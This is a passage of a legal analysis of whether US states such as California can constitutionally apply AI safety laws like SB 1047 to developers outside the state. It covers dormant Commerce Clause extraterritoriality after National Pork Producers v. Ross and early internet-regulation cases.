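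Wiener denied that the bill amounted to a ban on open source. He was right about the final text, since developers could still publish a very large model if it lacked catastrophic capabilities. But the coalition had some basis for the word "gradual", because more models would fail the test each year if each generation is more capable and safeguards remain easy to remove. Supporters of the bill could reply that nobody should publish those models.

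### Who the bill covered

The final bill did not require developers to have a connection to California. It defined a developer as a "person" who trains a covered model, and a person as any individual, company or other private organisation, without mentioning California. The definition of critical infrastructure did refer to effects "in the state", but this limited only one type of harm. The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computation to train a covered model, without saying where the cluster had to be.

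Taken literally, the bill therefore required a company that trained a covered model in Texas, for its own use there, to send a safety protocol to California's attorney general before training began. Law A, the hypothetical law with no in-state trigger, would not cover that company because it applies only when a developer releases weights.

In the summer of 2024, the two sides disagreed about whether the bill covered companies outside California. Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains start-ups, organised a letter of opposition that more than 140 technology companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The letter said that "Non-Californian companies will be free from this burden as written", and that this gave developers a massive incentive to leave. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*,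 Wiener (2024) called this false. He wrote on 1 July that the bill, like the state's data privacy laws, applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered.

But the bill contained no such condition, as Ramaswamy pointed out in his reply. It could cover a developer with no customers in California or other dealings with the state. Lawmakers amended the bill twice after that letter without adding the condition. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of Wiener's 21 August reply to OpenAI, he still described the bill as applying to all companies doing business in California.

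A court would probably have narrowed the bill by applying the presumption from *Sullivan* against reading state statutes to govern conduct outside the state. Wiener's letters would have been some evidence for a "doing business" limit, though one senator's account is weak evidence of what the whole legislature meant. The court could also have adopted Y Combinator's narrower reading.

The committee analyses do not resolve this, because they measure the bill's scope mainly by model size. The Senate Judiciary Committee observed that only a handful of organisations could reach the computation threshold, and that the companies concerned had already made similar safety commitments to the White House. The Assembly committee stressed the $100 million cost and did not discuss the Commerce Clause.

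### Whether companies would leave

Wiener replied that relocating would not help developers avoid the bill. A laboratory in Austin would still want customers in California, he argued, and could escape the bill only by giving up the world's fifth-largest economy. He added that critics had also predicted an exodus over the state's privacy law, and that San Francisco had "quickly" recovered after people declared its technology scene finished.

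Andreessen Horowitz replied with examples of companies that had moved or expanded elsewhere. HP Enterprise and Tesla had moved their headquarters to Texas, and Apple was building a large campus in North Carolina. San Francisco and San Jose had both lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. These examples are evidence of California's general business climate, but they reveal little about the effect of AI safety duties, which did not exist yet. The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) predicted that small teams would move to other states or countries, and pointed out that even a slight migration would hurt a state budget that depends heavily on capital gains taxes.

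Ramaswamy's better evidence was that Apple and Meta had recently announced they would withhold some AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. Neither company had to relocate to do this. A provider of hosted models could likewise respond to a strict California law by refusing to serve Californians, which is arguably a more realistic risk than relocation.

### Policy objections and a constitutional one

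Many opponents thought AI safety was a job for the federal government. The California Chamber of Commerce argued in April that Washington was already addressing the issue appropriately (CalChamber 2024). A coalition it led wanted the state to wait until the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, finished its work on standards. The venture capital association feared the bill would undermine federal safety initiatives. OpenAI also opposed the bill. In his August reply to the company, Wiener rejected the idea that California should leave AI regulation to Congress. He had made a similar argument in the spring, when he told the Senate committee that joint action by Congress and the White House was in doubt.

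These arguments concern which government would regulate better. A person could accept all of them and still think SB 1047 constitutional, because they do not show that a state lacks the power to act while Congress is silent. The bill also allowed for later federal action, since it would not have applied to the extent that federal law preempted it.

In a public letter in June, Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment (quoted in Fortune 2024). Ramaswamy added a constitutional argument for the firm in his August letter, claiming that the bill "unlawfully interferes with interstate commerce". Citing *Pike*, he argued that its burdens were "tremendous" and its benefits to California "essentially nil", because federal law already punished people who built biological weapons or carried out large cyberattacks. He also relied on *National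 Pork Producers* for the principle that a state may legislate only for its own territory, and objected that the bill lacked "any nexus between its requirements and the state of California".

The letter gives little support for its claim about burdens. It lists duties and describes the legal bills that start-ups would face, but it does not estimate what compliance would cost any developer, inside or outside California. Its claim about benefits is also weaker than it sounds, because a law against using a biological weapon does not require developers to check whether a model helps people make one.

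The territorial argument was stronger, but Ramaswamy undercut it by writing that the bill would not regulate developers outside California, so developers could avoid it by leaving the state. This is a reasonable prediction if courts apply the presumption against extraterritorial reach. But if the bill applies only within California, it does not regulate conduct in Texas, and much of the constitutional complaint disappears. The firm could still argue in the alternative that the bill either covers everyone and is unlawful or covers only Californians and is futile.

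Newsom adopted neither half of this argument. He objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He did not mention the Commerce Clause or open-source models. He agreed with Wiener on state power, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act. The veto is therefore not evidence that he thought the bill exceeded California's authority. He convened a working group on frontier models and a year later signed Wiener's SB 53, which, like SB 1047, has no in-state trigger.

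### The difficulty with escape

The dispute over relocation exposed a problem for any state that wants to regulate AI models. If developers can escape a law by moving, it protects residents only until they do. A law that still applies after they move is more likely to regulate what companies do elsewhere, which strengthens the constitutional objection.

California would have regulated only its own developers under Y Combinator's reading of SB 1047. That would have covered much of the industry at first, since Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in the state. But a company that moved to Austin could have skipped the tests and still supplied its model to people in Fresno. Under the literal reading, no developer could have avoided the bill by moving, and California would have set conditions on training runs with no connection to the state.

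Wiener tried to find a position between these two, and his reading works fairly well for companies that sell access to hosted models. Such a company can leave California's jurisdiction only by giving up its Californian customers, who are then protected because they no longer have access to the model. A constitutional question remains because, as under Law B, a company that stays in the California market would have to follow the state's rules for every covered model it trains, including any that it offers only in other states.

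Wiener's compromise works less well for downloadable weights. The Texas developer has no Californian customers to lose. Unless free downloads count as doing business in the state, the law does not cover the developer, even though people in Fresno can download its untested model. To cover it, California would need a trigger based on something other than business, such as offering the weights or the harm they cause, or no trigger at all.

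How much this gap mattered in 2024 is debatable. A company that can spend $100 million on computing power for one model will usually want revenue from California and may well have staff there. Few companies would have lacked such ties, but even one could release a dangerous model that anyone in the state could download.

### Which arguments became legal ones

The complaint that SB 1047 lacked a link with California has carried over most directly into legal discussion. MultiState counts such a link as a possible defence of New York's RAISE Act. Farlow thinks state AI laws are most vulnerable on Ramaswamy's two grounds, extraterritoriality and undue burden, and xAI used similar grounds in its Colorado suit.

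The open-source objection has changed more. In 2024, people who raised it mostly talked about innovation, competition and research. The part that is useful in a Commerce Clause case is developers' loss of control over a model after release, which Allon Kedem raised on a16z's panel. A developer that cannot keep its model out of one state may have to follow that state's rules everywhere. The preference for federal rules has become the campaign for preemption, which does not depend on the dormant Commerce Clause.

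The relocation argument is harder to use in court. The Constitution does not forbid a state from driving away its own companies with a law that treats everyone alike. A developer that says it can avoid the law by moving to Texas will also struggle to show that the law controls what it does there.

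## When a state regulates conduct outside its borders

A state safety law that still applies to a developer after it moves to Texas may conflict with the extraterritoriality rule, which bars a state from regulating conduct wholly outside its borders. Few lawyers doubt that some such limit exists. California could not set the speed limit in Houston, for example, even for Californians driving there. But judges disagree about how far the limit extends, and since 2023 they have also disagreed about whether it comes from the dormant Commerce Clause.

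### From milk prices to a general rule

The rule began with a case about milk prices, *Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig* (1935). New York had set a minimum price for milk and banned the sale of milk that dealers had bought for less in other states. The Supreme Court struck down the ban, and Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote that New York could not project its legislation into Vermont by regulating the price of milk there.

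In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), four justices stated the broader principle that the Commerce Clause bars a state from directly regulating transactions wholly outside its territory. The case concerned an Illinois law that let state officials hold up takeover bids for companies with certain ties to Illinois, even if none of the shareholders lived there. The four were one vote short of a majority on that principle, so later courts did not have to follow it. The Court instead struck down the law because of its burden on interstate commerce.

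*Brown-Forman* (1986) and *Healy* (1989) were again about prices. New York and Connecticut had required distillers and brewers to affirm that they charged no more in the state than elsewhere, which made it harder to cut prices elsewhere. The Court struck down both laws. In *Healy*, Justice Harry Blackmun summed up the cases in very broad terms, in a passage that the law professor Brannon Denning quotes at length in his article *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. Blackmun wrote that a state could not apply its law to commerce wholly outside its borders, "whether or not the commerce has effects within the State". The "critical inquiry" was whether a law in practice controlled conduct elsewhere, and judges had to consider what would happen if every state passed a similar law. A state also could not make an outside merchant obtain its approval before doing business in another state.

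Read literally, *Healy* would have put most state safety duties on downloadable models in doubt, since a developer with one public file may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. The Supreme Court retreated from that reading in 2003, when it upheld a Maine drug-rebate programme partly because Maine did not regulate the price of any sale outside the state. Lower courts continued to quote *Healy* after that decision.

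### What the Supreme Court decided in *Ross*

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), or *Ross*, was about Proposition 12, which more than 60% of California voters approved in 2018. It bans the sale in California of pork from pigs kept in cages too small for them to lie down, stand up fully or turn around, or from the offspring of sows kept that way. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the farms that had to change were in other states. Two farming groups sued. They conceded that the law did not discriminate but argued that the price cases had created an "almost per se" rule, a nearly automatic ban, against state laws that have the practical effect of controlling commerce elsewhere.

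All nine justices rejected that rule, as NYU's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry* (2023) emphasises. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the Court that the farming groups had "read too much into too little". He described the laws in *Baldwin*, *Brown-Forman* and *Healy* as deliberate attempts to deprive people in other states of a competitive advantage. He also worried that the proposed rule would cast doubt on laws whose validity nobody had questioned, because "many (maybe most)" state laws influence behaviour elsewhere in a national market.

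The Court did not overrule the price cases. A state still may not tie the price of goods sold within its borders to prices in other states. But Gorsuch's explanation makes these cases much less useful to AI developers. If the Court struck down the price laws because they were protectionist, those decisions are weak precedent against a safety law that treats local and outside companies alike. Developers would prefer a broader reading, which some judges still accept, that also forbids a state to control a transaction elsewhere even when its law isn't protectionist.

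Gorsuch dealt with *Edgar* in a footnote. The Illinois takeover law had directly regulated transactions outside the state, he wrote, whereas Proposition 12 regulated only sales in California. He added that *Edgar* may have been less about the Commerce Clause than about the territorial limits of state power. In *Flynt v. Bonta*, federal appeals judge Daniel Bress (2025) reads the footnote as leaving open whether the Constitution forbids a state to directly regulate transactions elsewhere when the people involved have "no connection to the State". The Texas developer would describe its own case in much the same way, and the state would answer that a resident's download is a connection.

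Denning thinks *Ross* ended extraterritoriality as a branch of the dormant Commerce Clause and left other parts of the Constitution to limit states' territorial reach. *The Gadfly of the Dormant Commerce Clause*, a law review article, finds that the doctrine survives in a narrower form, in which courts ask whether a law "directly" regulates commerce wholly outside the state and no longer look for practical effects. The second view better describes what most courts have done since 2023, although at least one federal judge has agreed with Denning.

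### Effects, direct regulation and conditions on sale

A state law can have effects in other states without regulating conduct there. Suppose New York requires chatbots offered to New Yorkers to refuse to answer certain questions about pathogens, and a company adopts the same safeguard nationwide because maintaining one version is cheaper. Texans then get the safeguard too, but New York has regulated only its own market. After *Ross*, such effects alone do not breach the extraterritoriality rule.

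Direct regulation means that a state orders or penalises the conduct itself. If New York fined a Texas company for failing to test a model it supplied only to Texans, New York would be directly regulating conduct in Texas.

A ban on in-state sales can look like direct regulation of out-of-state conduct when it depends on how the product was made. Proposition 12, California's pork law, was such a ban. It described conditions on Iowa farms in some detail, but an Iowa farmer who did not supply California could ignore it. In *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Kwame Raoul*, a case about Illinois drug prices, Chief Judge Virginia Kendall (2025) wrote that the pork law regulated commerce inside the state on the basis of earlier conduct elsewhere, while the Illinois law "regulates upstream commerce based on downstream effects".

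Legislators can often write the same requirement as a rule about conduct or as a condition on sales within the state. "Every farmer must give sows room to turn around" and "no one may sell pork here unless the sow had room to turn around" demand the same thing of a farmer who supplies the state. The sale ban regulates the state's own market because, unlike the first rule, it doesn't apply to farmers who don't supply the state.

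Supplying a product in one state is harder to separate from conduct in another when the product is publicly posted weights. An ordinary public upload makes the model available in every state, whereas a pig farmer can choose to sell only to Iowans. Pork producers also raise the pig in one place and sell the meat in another, often through separate companies, so a court can distinguish the regulated sale from the farming. A Texas developer finishes its work in Texas and supplies Californians with the same upload. A judge could reasonably treat that upload as conduct in Texas or as an offer in California, and much of the case would depend on that choice.

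### Factories, auctions and college sports

The closest older precedent is *Legato Vapors, LLC v. David Cook* (2017), in which Judge David Hamilton wrote for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Indiana required manufacturers of e-cigarette liquid to hold a state permit if anyone sold their products there. To get a permit, manufacturers anywhere in the country had to have a "clean room" for mixing and bottling, clean their equipment according to Indiana's commercial-kitchen rules, and sign a five-year contract with an outside security firm. The firm's employees had to include a certified Rolling Steel Fire Door Technician. Another court had found that only one security firm in the United States qualified, and it was in Indiana.

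Hamilton noted signs of protectionism but did not base the decision on them. He held that Indiana could set even-handed purity standards for liquids sold in the state but could not pursue the same goal by directly regulating factories in other states. He also thought Indiana had no power over a manufacturer's sale to an out-of-state distributor merely because the distributor resold the liquid in Indiana. To avoid being covered by the law, a manufacturer would have needed an "effective, perhaps even foolproof, guarantee" against resale there. The Texas developer could hardly get a similar guarantee from anonymous downloaders. But Hamilton left open whether a manufacturer's direct online sales to Indiana residents took place wholly outside the state. A download from the developer's own public page is closer to those sales than to a distributor's resale.

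A duty to test a model falls somewhere between a purity standard and a clean-room rule. It concerns what the finished product can do, but it also governs what staff in Texas must do before release. Indiana argued that it could not practically regulate the quality of vaping liquid without regulating how companies made it, and lost partly because it offered no evidence. A state might do better with AI, since people cannot discover a model's dangerous capabilities by reading its weights. Its argument would be stronger still if the law specified what a developer must find out and let the developer choose the method. A rule on which security contractor the developer must hire would be much closer to Indiana's.

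California required sellers of fine art to pay the artist 5% of the price if the sale took place in California or the seller lived there. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies, Inc.* (2015), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, struck down the clause about sellers who lived in California but left the rule for sales in California in force. Judge Susan Graber gave the example of a Californian with a part-time apartment in New York who buys a sculpture there from a North Dakota artist and later sells it to a friend in New York. California would have demanded a royalty even if the sculpture had never been in California. Judge Stephen Reinhardt agreed that California could not impose duties on New York auction houses, but he thought it could make its own residents share their profits. Under the majority's view, living in California did not make a seller's New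 York sale subject to California's power, which matters for any law that relies on a developer's ties to the state.

Developers might also cite *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Robert F. Miller* (1993). Nevada had given people accused of breaking college-sports rules new procedural rights, including a right to confront witnesses. The association needed uniform procedures and could not escape the law by expelling its Nevada members, so it would have had to follow Nevada's procedures in every state. Judge Ferdinand Fernandez held the law invalid for that reason and because other states might impose conflicting rules. A developer that releases one model file for the whole country faces a similar problem. But Fernandez relied on the "practical effect" language that the Supreme Court has since refused to treat as a general rule. Nevada's law also applied only to associations with members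 in at least 40 states, while AI safety laws cover local companies too.

### How appeals courts have applied the rule since *Ross*

In *Flynt*, the Ninth Circuit upheld a California rule intended to affect investments outside the state. The rule bars anyone who owns more than 1% of a business offering casino-style gambling, even in a state where such gambling is legal, from holding a licence to run a California cardroom, where customers play against one another. Three cardroom operators argued that this stopped them investing in casinos with no connection to California. Judge Bress rejected the argument, reasoning that California was attaching a condition to a licence for activity in California, not regulating the casinos or the investments.

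A state could similarly defend AI duties as conditions on doing business with its residents. The analogy to *Flynt* has limits, because the plaintiffs there were Californians who wanted a state licence in an industry that states have long controlled closely. A software company usually doesn't need a state licence to publish a model.

The Eighth Circuit was more receptive to a territorial challenge in *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025). Minnesota prohibited manufacturers from imposing excessive price increases on generic drugs that reached Minnesota consumers. Manufacturers mostly sell to national wholesalers, and none of the three largest is a Minnesota company. The state conceded that it could penalise a Colorado manufacturer for the price it charged a New Jersey distributor if the drugs ended up in Minnesota. Judge Jonathan Kobes compared the case to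 *Edgar* and concluded that the law was probably invalid because it controlled the price of sales wholly outside the state. He also concluded that the manufacturers did not have to show discrimination. The court refused to rehear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Denies Rehearing of Minnesota Drug Price Law Pause* (2025).

Kendall reached the opposite result three months later on a similar Illinois law. She thought Kobes had misread *Ross*. In her view, the price cases were about protectionism, and Illinois had not favoured its own companies. The manufacturers could then rely only on *Edgar*, which had never had majority support on this point. She also doubted that *Legato Vapors* was still sound. The manufacturers appealed, and the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports them. An order in the Seventh Circuit's *Association for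 Accessible Medicines v. Kwame Raoul* (2026) shows that the parties were still filing briefs in July 2026. The court's decision will matter for Illinois's AI law because the same circuit's precedents apply to it.

The manufacturer in the drug cases, like the Texas developer, may have no dealings with the person who eventually brings the product into the state. But Minnesota set a price, and price control is the only kind of regulation the Supreme Court has repeatedly condemned in this area. A court could therefore agree with all of Kobes's opinion and still uphold a testing requirement.

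*Rhode Island Truck Center, LLC v. Daimler Trucks North America, LLC*, a First Circuit decision from July 2026, is more helpful to developers because it was not about prices. Rhode Island requires vehicle manufacturers to notify an existing dealer before opening a competing dealership nearby, and lets the dealer object. Because the state is small, nearby locations are often in Massachusetts. When Daimler added a truck dealership there, a Rhode Island dealer tried to have it removed. The First Circuit knew of no other state that extended this kind of protection across its border.

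The court held that applying the law in Massachusetts violated the dormant Commerce Clause. According to *First Circuit Rejects Rhode Island's Cross-Border Dealer Reach*, an account by the law firm BFKN, the court distinguished *Ross* because Rhode Island was directly regulating Daimler's agreement with a Massachusetts dealer. It also considered the law's protectionism, its effect on sales in another state, Rhode Island's weak ties to the new dealership and the risk of conflicting obligations. So at least one appeals court still applies a territorial limit to laws that do not control prices. The decision does not establish that this limit would invalidate a law with no protectionist element, such as an AI safety law.

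The remedy the dealer sought also mattered. Seyfarth, another law firm, points out that the dealer wanted the Massachusetts dealership removed, and that the court suggested a damages claim might have raised a different question. This distinction would help a state that makes developers pay for local harm instead of controlling what they may publish.

### Other places to find the limit

If courts conclude that the dormant Commerce Clause contains no separate territorial rule, developers can turn to other parts of the Constitution. The court in Kendall expressly left this possibility open. The drug manufacturers had raised due process and the "horizontal separation of powers" in their complaint but had not relied on either when they asked for an injunction.

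Courts read the Fourteenth Amendment's Due Process Clause to require a fair connection between a state and the conduct to which it applies its law. In *Allstate Insurance v. Hague* (1981), the Supreme Court asked whether a state's contacts with a dispute, and the interests they created, made applying its own law neither arbitrary nor fundamentally unfair. The test is not demanding, and harm to a resident would often help satisfy it. A single download that harmed nobody would be a much weaker connection.

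Due process also limits the size of a penalty. *BMW v. Gore* (1996) concerned a repainted car sold as new. As Denning recounts, the jury based damages partly on the number of similar sales in other states, including some states that did not treat the practice as fraud. The Supreme Court held the award unconstitutional. A state that punished a developer for every download in the country would risk the same objection.

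The Full Faith and Credit Clause requires each state to respect the laws, records and court judgments of the others. Justice Brett Kavanaugh mentioned it in *Ross* as a possible ground for challenging laws like Proposition 12, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. The clause seems less promising for the Texas developer, because it does not generally require a state to apply another state's statute instead of its own. The argument would be somewhat stronger if a Texas law expressly protected the release of untested weights.

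Lawyers infer the "horizontal separation of powers" from the Constitution's system of equal states, each governing its own territory, rather than from any one clause. It fits the Texas developer's complaint best, since the complaint is about who has authority over Texas and would be the same if no money changed hands. But courts have said little about what the principle forbids, so a judge who relied on it would have few precedents to follow.

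Some scholars would abandon the territorial inquiry under the Commerce Clause. Kalen (2026), in *Pork Producers, Product Bans, and Petering Out Formant Commerce Clause Extraterritoriality Inquiries*, would have courts look for intentional discrimination instead. Sidhu (2021), in *Interstate Commerce x Due Process*, records a common criticism that the territorial rule is unnecessary because modern companies can easily comply with different rules in different states. This criticism may hold for companies that ship labelled goods, but it is weaker where the product is one public file.

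It matters which constitutional clause the limit comes from, because Congress can consent to state laws that would otherwise violate the dormant Commerce Clause, as it did for the insurance taxes upheld in *Prudential*, but cannot simply waive a company's right to due process. A developer that sues only under the Commerce Clause also risks losing in a court that shares Kendall's view, even if another clause would have protected it.

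### Whether AI safety laws cross the line

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that state AI laws breach the territorial limit. For example, a company trains a frontier model once for every market, so a state that dictates how the company trains it decides for the whole country. People in other states have to live with that decision, although they cannot vote for or against the legislators who made it. On this view, each state should regulate how people use AI within its borders and leave regulation of model development to Congress or the state where it happens.

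In *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo for an industry group, the law firm Arnold & Porter writes that states are on "relatively firm ground" when they regulate AI developed, deployed or sold within their borders. It thinks a North Dakota law could be vulnerable if it governed AI development everywhere on the basis of the state's interest in safe AI. The firm also thinks that a company's having an office or some customers in a state may not justify that state regulating the company's work elsewhere if the work has only minimal effects in the state.

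The usual reply is that a state may protect its residents from harm that starts elsewhere. A factory that poisons a river can be held responsible downstream even if its pipes are in another state. Similarly, a developer that publishes a model capable of helping people make biological weapons can foresee that someone in Illinois will download it and that people there could die. Arnold & Porter accepts part of this reasoning. It reads *Ross* to mean that a state's power over conduct outside its borders may depend on how extensive the consequences are within them, and that the constitutional objection is strongest where the conduct neither aims at nor causes harm in the state.

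But most developers do not intend any harm, so the reply works only if foreseeable harm is enough to give a state authority. For a public release, that would give authority to all 50 states. Supporters can argue that every state already has authority over a car maker whose brakes might fail there. The comparison is convincing for lawsuits after an injury, but less so for a duty to test before release, which also covers the many models that will never hurt anyone. It is weaker still for rules about models that a company never releases. Foreseeable harm therefore gives a state a good argument for regulating dangerous releases, but not unlimited authority over research in Texas.

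### The Texas developer under Laws A to E

These are the likely results under the territorial limit alone. A law that passes can still fail the undue-burden test.

| | Likely result | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Law A: tests and a safety plan before any release, anywhere | Invalid as applied to the Texas developer | A stranger's download is too weak a connection, and some part of the Constitution forbids direct regulation without a stronger one |
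| Law B: the same duties for every release by a company that does business in the state | Does not cover the Texas developer; uncertain for a company with customers in the state | Free downloads are not business; for other companies, the result depends on whether the court sees a condition on local business or regulation of releases elsewhere |
| Law C: the same duties before offering weights to people in the state | Probably valid | A public upload is an offer in the state |
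| Law D: liability for harm in the state | Probably valid | The harm was foreseeable, and the damages cover only harm in the state |
| Law E: publication and reporting by a company that does business in the state | Does not cover the Texas developer; probably valid for companies it covers | Free downloads are not business, and the duties do not become a way to control research elsewhere |

Law A is closest to the law that Gorsuch distinguished in his footnote. It would apply even if the developer gave its weights only to three hospitals in Dallas, and in that case the state would have almost no defence. The state has a stronger defence when the developer uploads the weights publicly, because residents can obtain the model and may suffer from its misuse. A judge who considered that connection sufficient could uphold Law A for public releases, but one who agreed with Kendall might reject the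 Commerce Clause claim and still rule for the developer on due process grounds. Either way, the state could probably keep enforcing the law against its own developers, as Indiana could against its own manufacturers after *Legato Vapors*.

For Law B, each side has a Ninth Circuit precedent. The state would cite *Flynt* to argue that a company wanting local customers must accept conditions on its conduct elsewhere. The company would cite *Sam Francis* to argue that a tie to California does not bring all its transactions under California law. *Flynt* is more recent, and the court took account of *Ross* in deciding it, but the rule in *Flynt* kept certain owners out of a local gambling business. Law B, by contrast, would govern a release offered only to customers in Ohio, which seems harder to justify as protection for the state's residents. This objection is much weaker if the company posts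 its weights publicly, because people in the state can then download them too.

Law C would follow the model of Proposition 12. It sets a condition for offering models to the state's own residents and does not regulate how Texans build models for other Texans. The developer may have to test every public release as a result, but after *Ross* that effect outside the state is not enough to invalidate the law. The difficulty is where the developer offers its weights. If a court decided that it offers them only in Texas, where it uploads them, Law C would regulate Texan conduct in much the same way as Law A. The state would have a stronger case against somebody who reposts the weights from a computer inside its borders.

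Law D looks the most traditional, since courts have long awarded damages for local injuries caused by products made elsewhere. The First Circuit's remark about damages supports this view. But liability can also change conduct in other states, and Denning argued that cities suing gun manufacturers were really trying to regulate how those companies operated elsewhere. Denning's argument is stronger against a court order controlling how a developer releases its next model than against damages for people injured by the last one. A court in the state would also need jurisdiction over the Texas developer. That is a separate due process question, and it could defeat the lawsuit before the court considered Law D.

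Law E's publication duties resemble the labelling rules that Hamilton contrasted with Indiana's factory rules. Other appeals courts had allowed Vermont to require labels on light bulbs containing mercury, and Ohio to regulate claims about hormones on milk labels, even though the manufacturers were outside those states. A safety framework tells the public more about a company's internal practices than a label does, but the company can still decide what those practices are. The legal risk grows if the state also supervises companies closely. Hamilton struck down Indiana's inspections of out-of-state factories to the extent that they enforced its invalid factory rules. An audit that checks whether a company has kept its published promises is easier to defend than one that enforces the state's own instructions for training a model.

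These duties are mild, but that would not help California much if the company had no connection to the state. Under a literal reading of SB 53, California would be requiring a document instead of a test, but it would still need to justify regulating a release in Texas to Texans.

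## How courts have treated state regulation of the internet

A developer that posts model weights publicly makes them available in every state with a single upload. Courts faced a similar problem in the late 1990s, when states began to regulate websites, chat rooms and email. The first courts to hear these cases sided with publishers, who could not tell where their readers were. Other courts, including most of the later ones, have upheld state laws, usually because a company could identify its users in one state and treat them differently.

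### New York's law on indecent material

In 1996 New York made it a felony, punishable by up to four years in prison, to use a computer to send minors sexual material that was "harmful to minors". The law covered people who gave the material away as well as those who sold it. A defendant could avoid conviction by showing, for example, that the website required a verified credit card or that they had taken reasonable steps to keep minors out.

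Librarians, booksellers, internet providers, artists and software publishers sued. In *American Libraries Ass'n v. Pataki* (1997), Judge Loretta Preska ordered the state not to enforce the law while the case continued. She relied entirely on the Commerce Clause. She put aside the plaintiffs' free-speech claim because the Supreme Court was about to rule on a similar federal statute.

Her decision relies heavily on her findings about the technology. After several days of evidence, she concluded that people who published online could not learn their readers' age or location, the two facts that mattered under the law. An internet address gave little indication of where its user was. During a demonstration in the New York courtroom, the plaintiffs' expert received a message from a colleague who believed the expert was in Cincinnati. People who put up web pages could not keep New Yorkers out, and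 someone who wrote to a mailing list with no New Yorkers on it could not stop one from joining later. Even an email between two New Yorkers might pass through other states on its way.

New York also suggested that much of this activity was not commerce, since many websites sold nothing. Preska disagreed. The Supreme Court had held in 1941 that the Commerce Clause protected poor people whom California wanted to keep out, whether or not anyone profited from their journey. She added that the internet was a "conduit for transporting digitized goods", including downloadable software. On this reasoning, the Texas developer can invoke the dormant Commerce Clause even though it gives its weights away.

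### Three grounds for one result

Preska gave three reasons for blocking the law. The first, based on the broad language of *Healy*, the beer-price case, was that New York was regulating conduct in other states. An artist in California who wanted to show his work online to a buyer in Oregon would risk prosecution in New York, because he could not hide the page from New Yorkers. If California preferred to protect his freedom of expression, New York's law would override that choice. One artist testified that he had already removed several pictures from his online studio.

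Her second reason was that the law failed the undue-burden test. She accepted that protecting children was a legitimate aim but thought this law would do little for them. It could not reach foreign websites, and nearly half of internet communications came from abroad. New York would struggle to prosecute people in other states, and it already had laws against obscenity, child pornography and luring children. A state investigator who had spent more than 600 hours on online crime could name only two cases that might have come under the new provision, neither of which led to a prosecution.

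Preska weighed this against a burden she called extreme. The state said only a small share of online material was harmful to minors. She replied that cautious people would remove far more than the law required, and pointed out that American communities had at various times found *Huckleberry Finn* and *The Color Purple* indecent. The director of a library system testified that he was worried about being arrested.

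The third reason was that the internet needed uniform national rules. Preska relied on transport cases in which the Supreme Court had struck down Arizona's limit on the length of trains and an Illinois rule requiring unusual mudguards on trucks. A truck driver could go around Illinois or change the mudguards at the border, she wrote, but an internet user could not avoid any state. Georgia had already made it a crime to communicate anonymously online, and Oklahoma had a law like New York's. Even identical laws would not have helped much, because what counts as harmful to minors depends on local standards. For example, *Angels in America*, a play about AIDS and homosexuality, won two Tony awards in New York, while a production in Charlotte led county officials to withdraw arts funding. Preska concluded that only Congress could legislate in this area.

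The first of these three reasons would probably fail today even if publishers still knew nothing about their readers, because *Ross* rejected the idea that effects in other states are enough to invalidate a law. The second applies a test that courts still recognise, but the result depends on how much compliance costs with current technology. Preska's point about foreign websites does not depend on technology in the same way, and developers can make a similar point about foreign models.

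The third reason was the most sweeping, since it would have barred nearly every state law about online activity. Some of the plaintiffs' lawyers hoped for that result. Chris Hansen of the American Civil Liberties Union said in the group's *New York Judge Prohibits State Regulation of Internet* that the ruling mattered more to business than to civil liberties, and he thought it should stop states from regulating the internet business. But it was a preliminary decision by one trial judge, and other courts were free to ignore it.

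### Three appeals courts follow *Pataki*

Early on, between 1999 and 2004, three federal appeals courts used Preska's reasoning against similar laws in New Mexico, Vermont and Virginia. Each court had already found that the law violated the First Amendment, so the Commerce Clause was a second reason for the result, which may be why the discussions of it are short. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Johnson* (1999), Judge Stephen Anderson remarked that he did not need to reach the Commerce Clause issue.

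Anderson adopted all three of Preska's grounds, and the facts were much the same. The trial judge had found it "impossible" for people who used email, chat rooms or the web to determine where their readers were, according to the ACLU's *List of Finding of Fact in Internet Censorship Case in New Mexico*. The state argued that its law banned only messages from one New Mexican to another whom the sender knew to be a minor. Anderson thought the text did not allow this reading, and added that such a narrow law would have almost no benefit.

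Virginia ran into the same difficulty in *PSINet, Inc. v. Chapman* (2004). It told the court that its law covered only websites based in Virginia or with some substantial connection to the state, but it did not explain what would count as a substantial connection. Judge James Spencer answered that a law limited in this way would be pointless, because young people could visit other websites. A state in this position can avoid regulating the whole country only by narrowing its law until it achieves nothing. Opponents of California's SB 1047 raised a similar problem when they predicted that developers would leave the state.

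The second half of this reasoning is weak. A narrow law normally imposes a small burden as well as providing a small benefit, so it need not fail the undue-burden test. Judge Paul Niemeyer, who dissented in the Virginia case, also pointed out that a legislature may address part of a problem without solving it all.

The Vermont case, *American Booksellers Foundation v. Dean* (2003), contains the most careful treatment of geography. The main plaintiff ran a website from Connecticut with information about sex for people with disabilities and illnesses. The trial court found that keeping out readers from particular states was still difficult. Chief Judge John Walker reasoned that someone in Connecticut who posted material only for other people in Connecticut would have to assume that a Vermonter might see it, and so would have to obey Vermont's law. He concluded that Vermont had "projected" its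 rule onto the rest of the nation.

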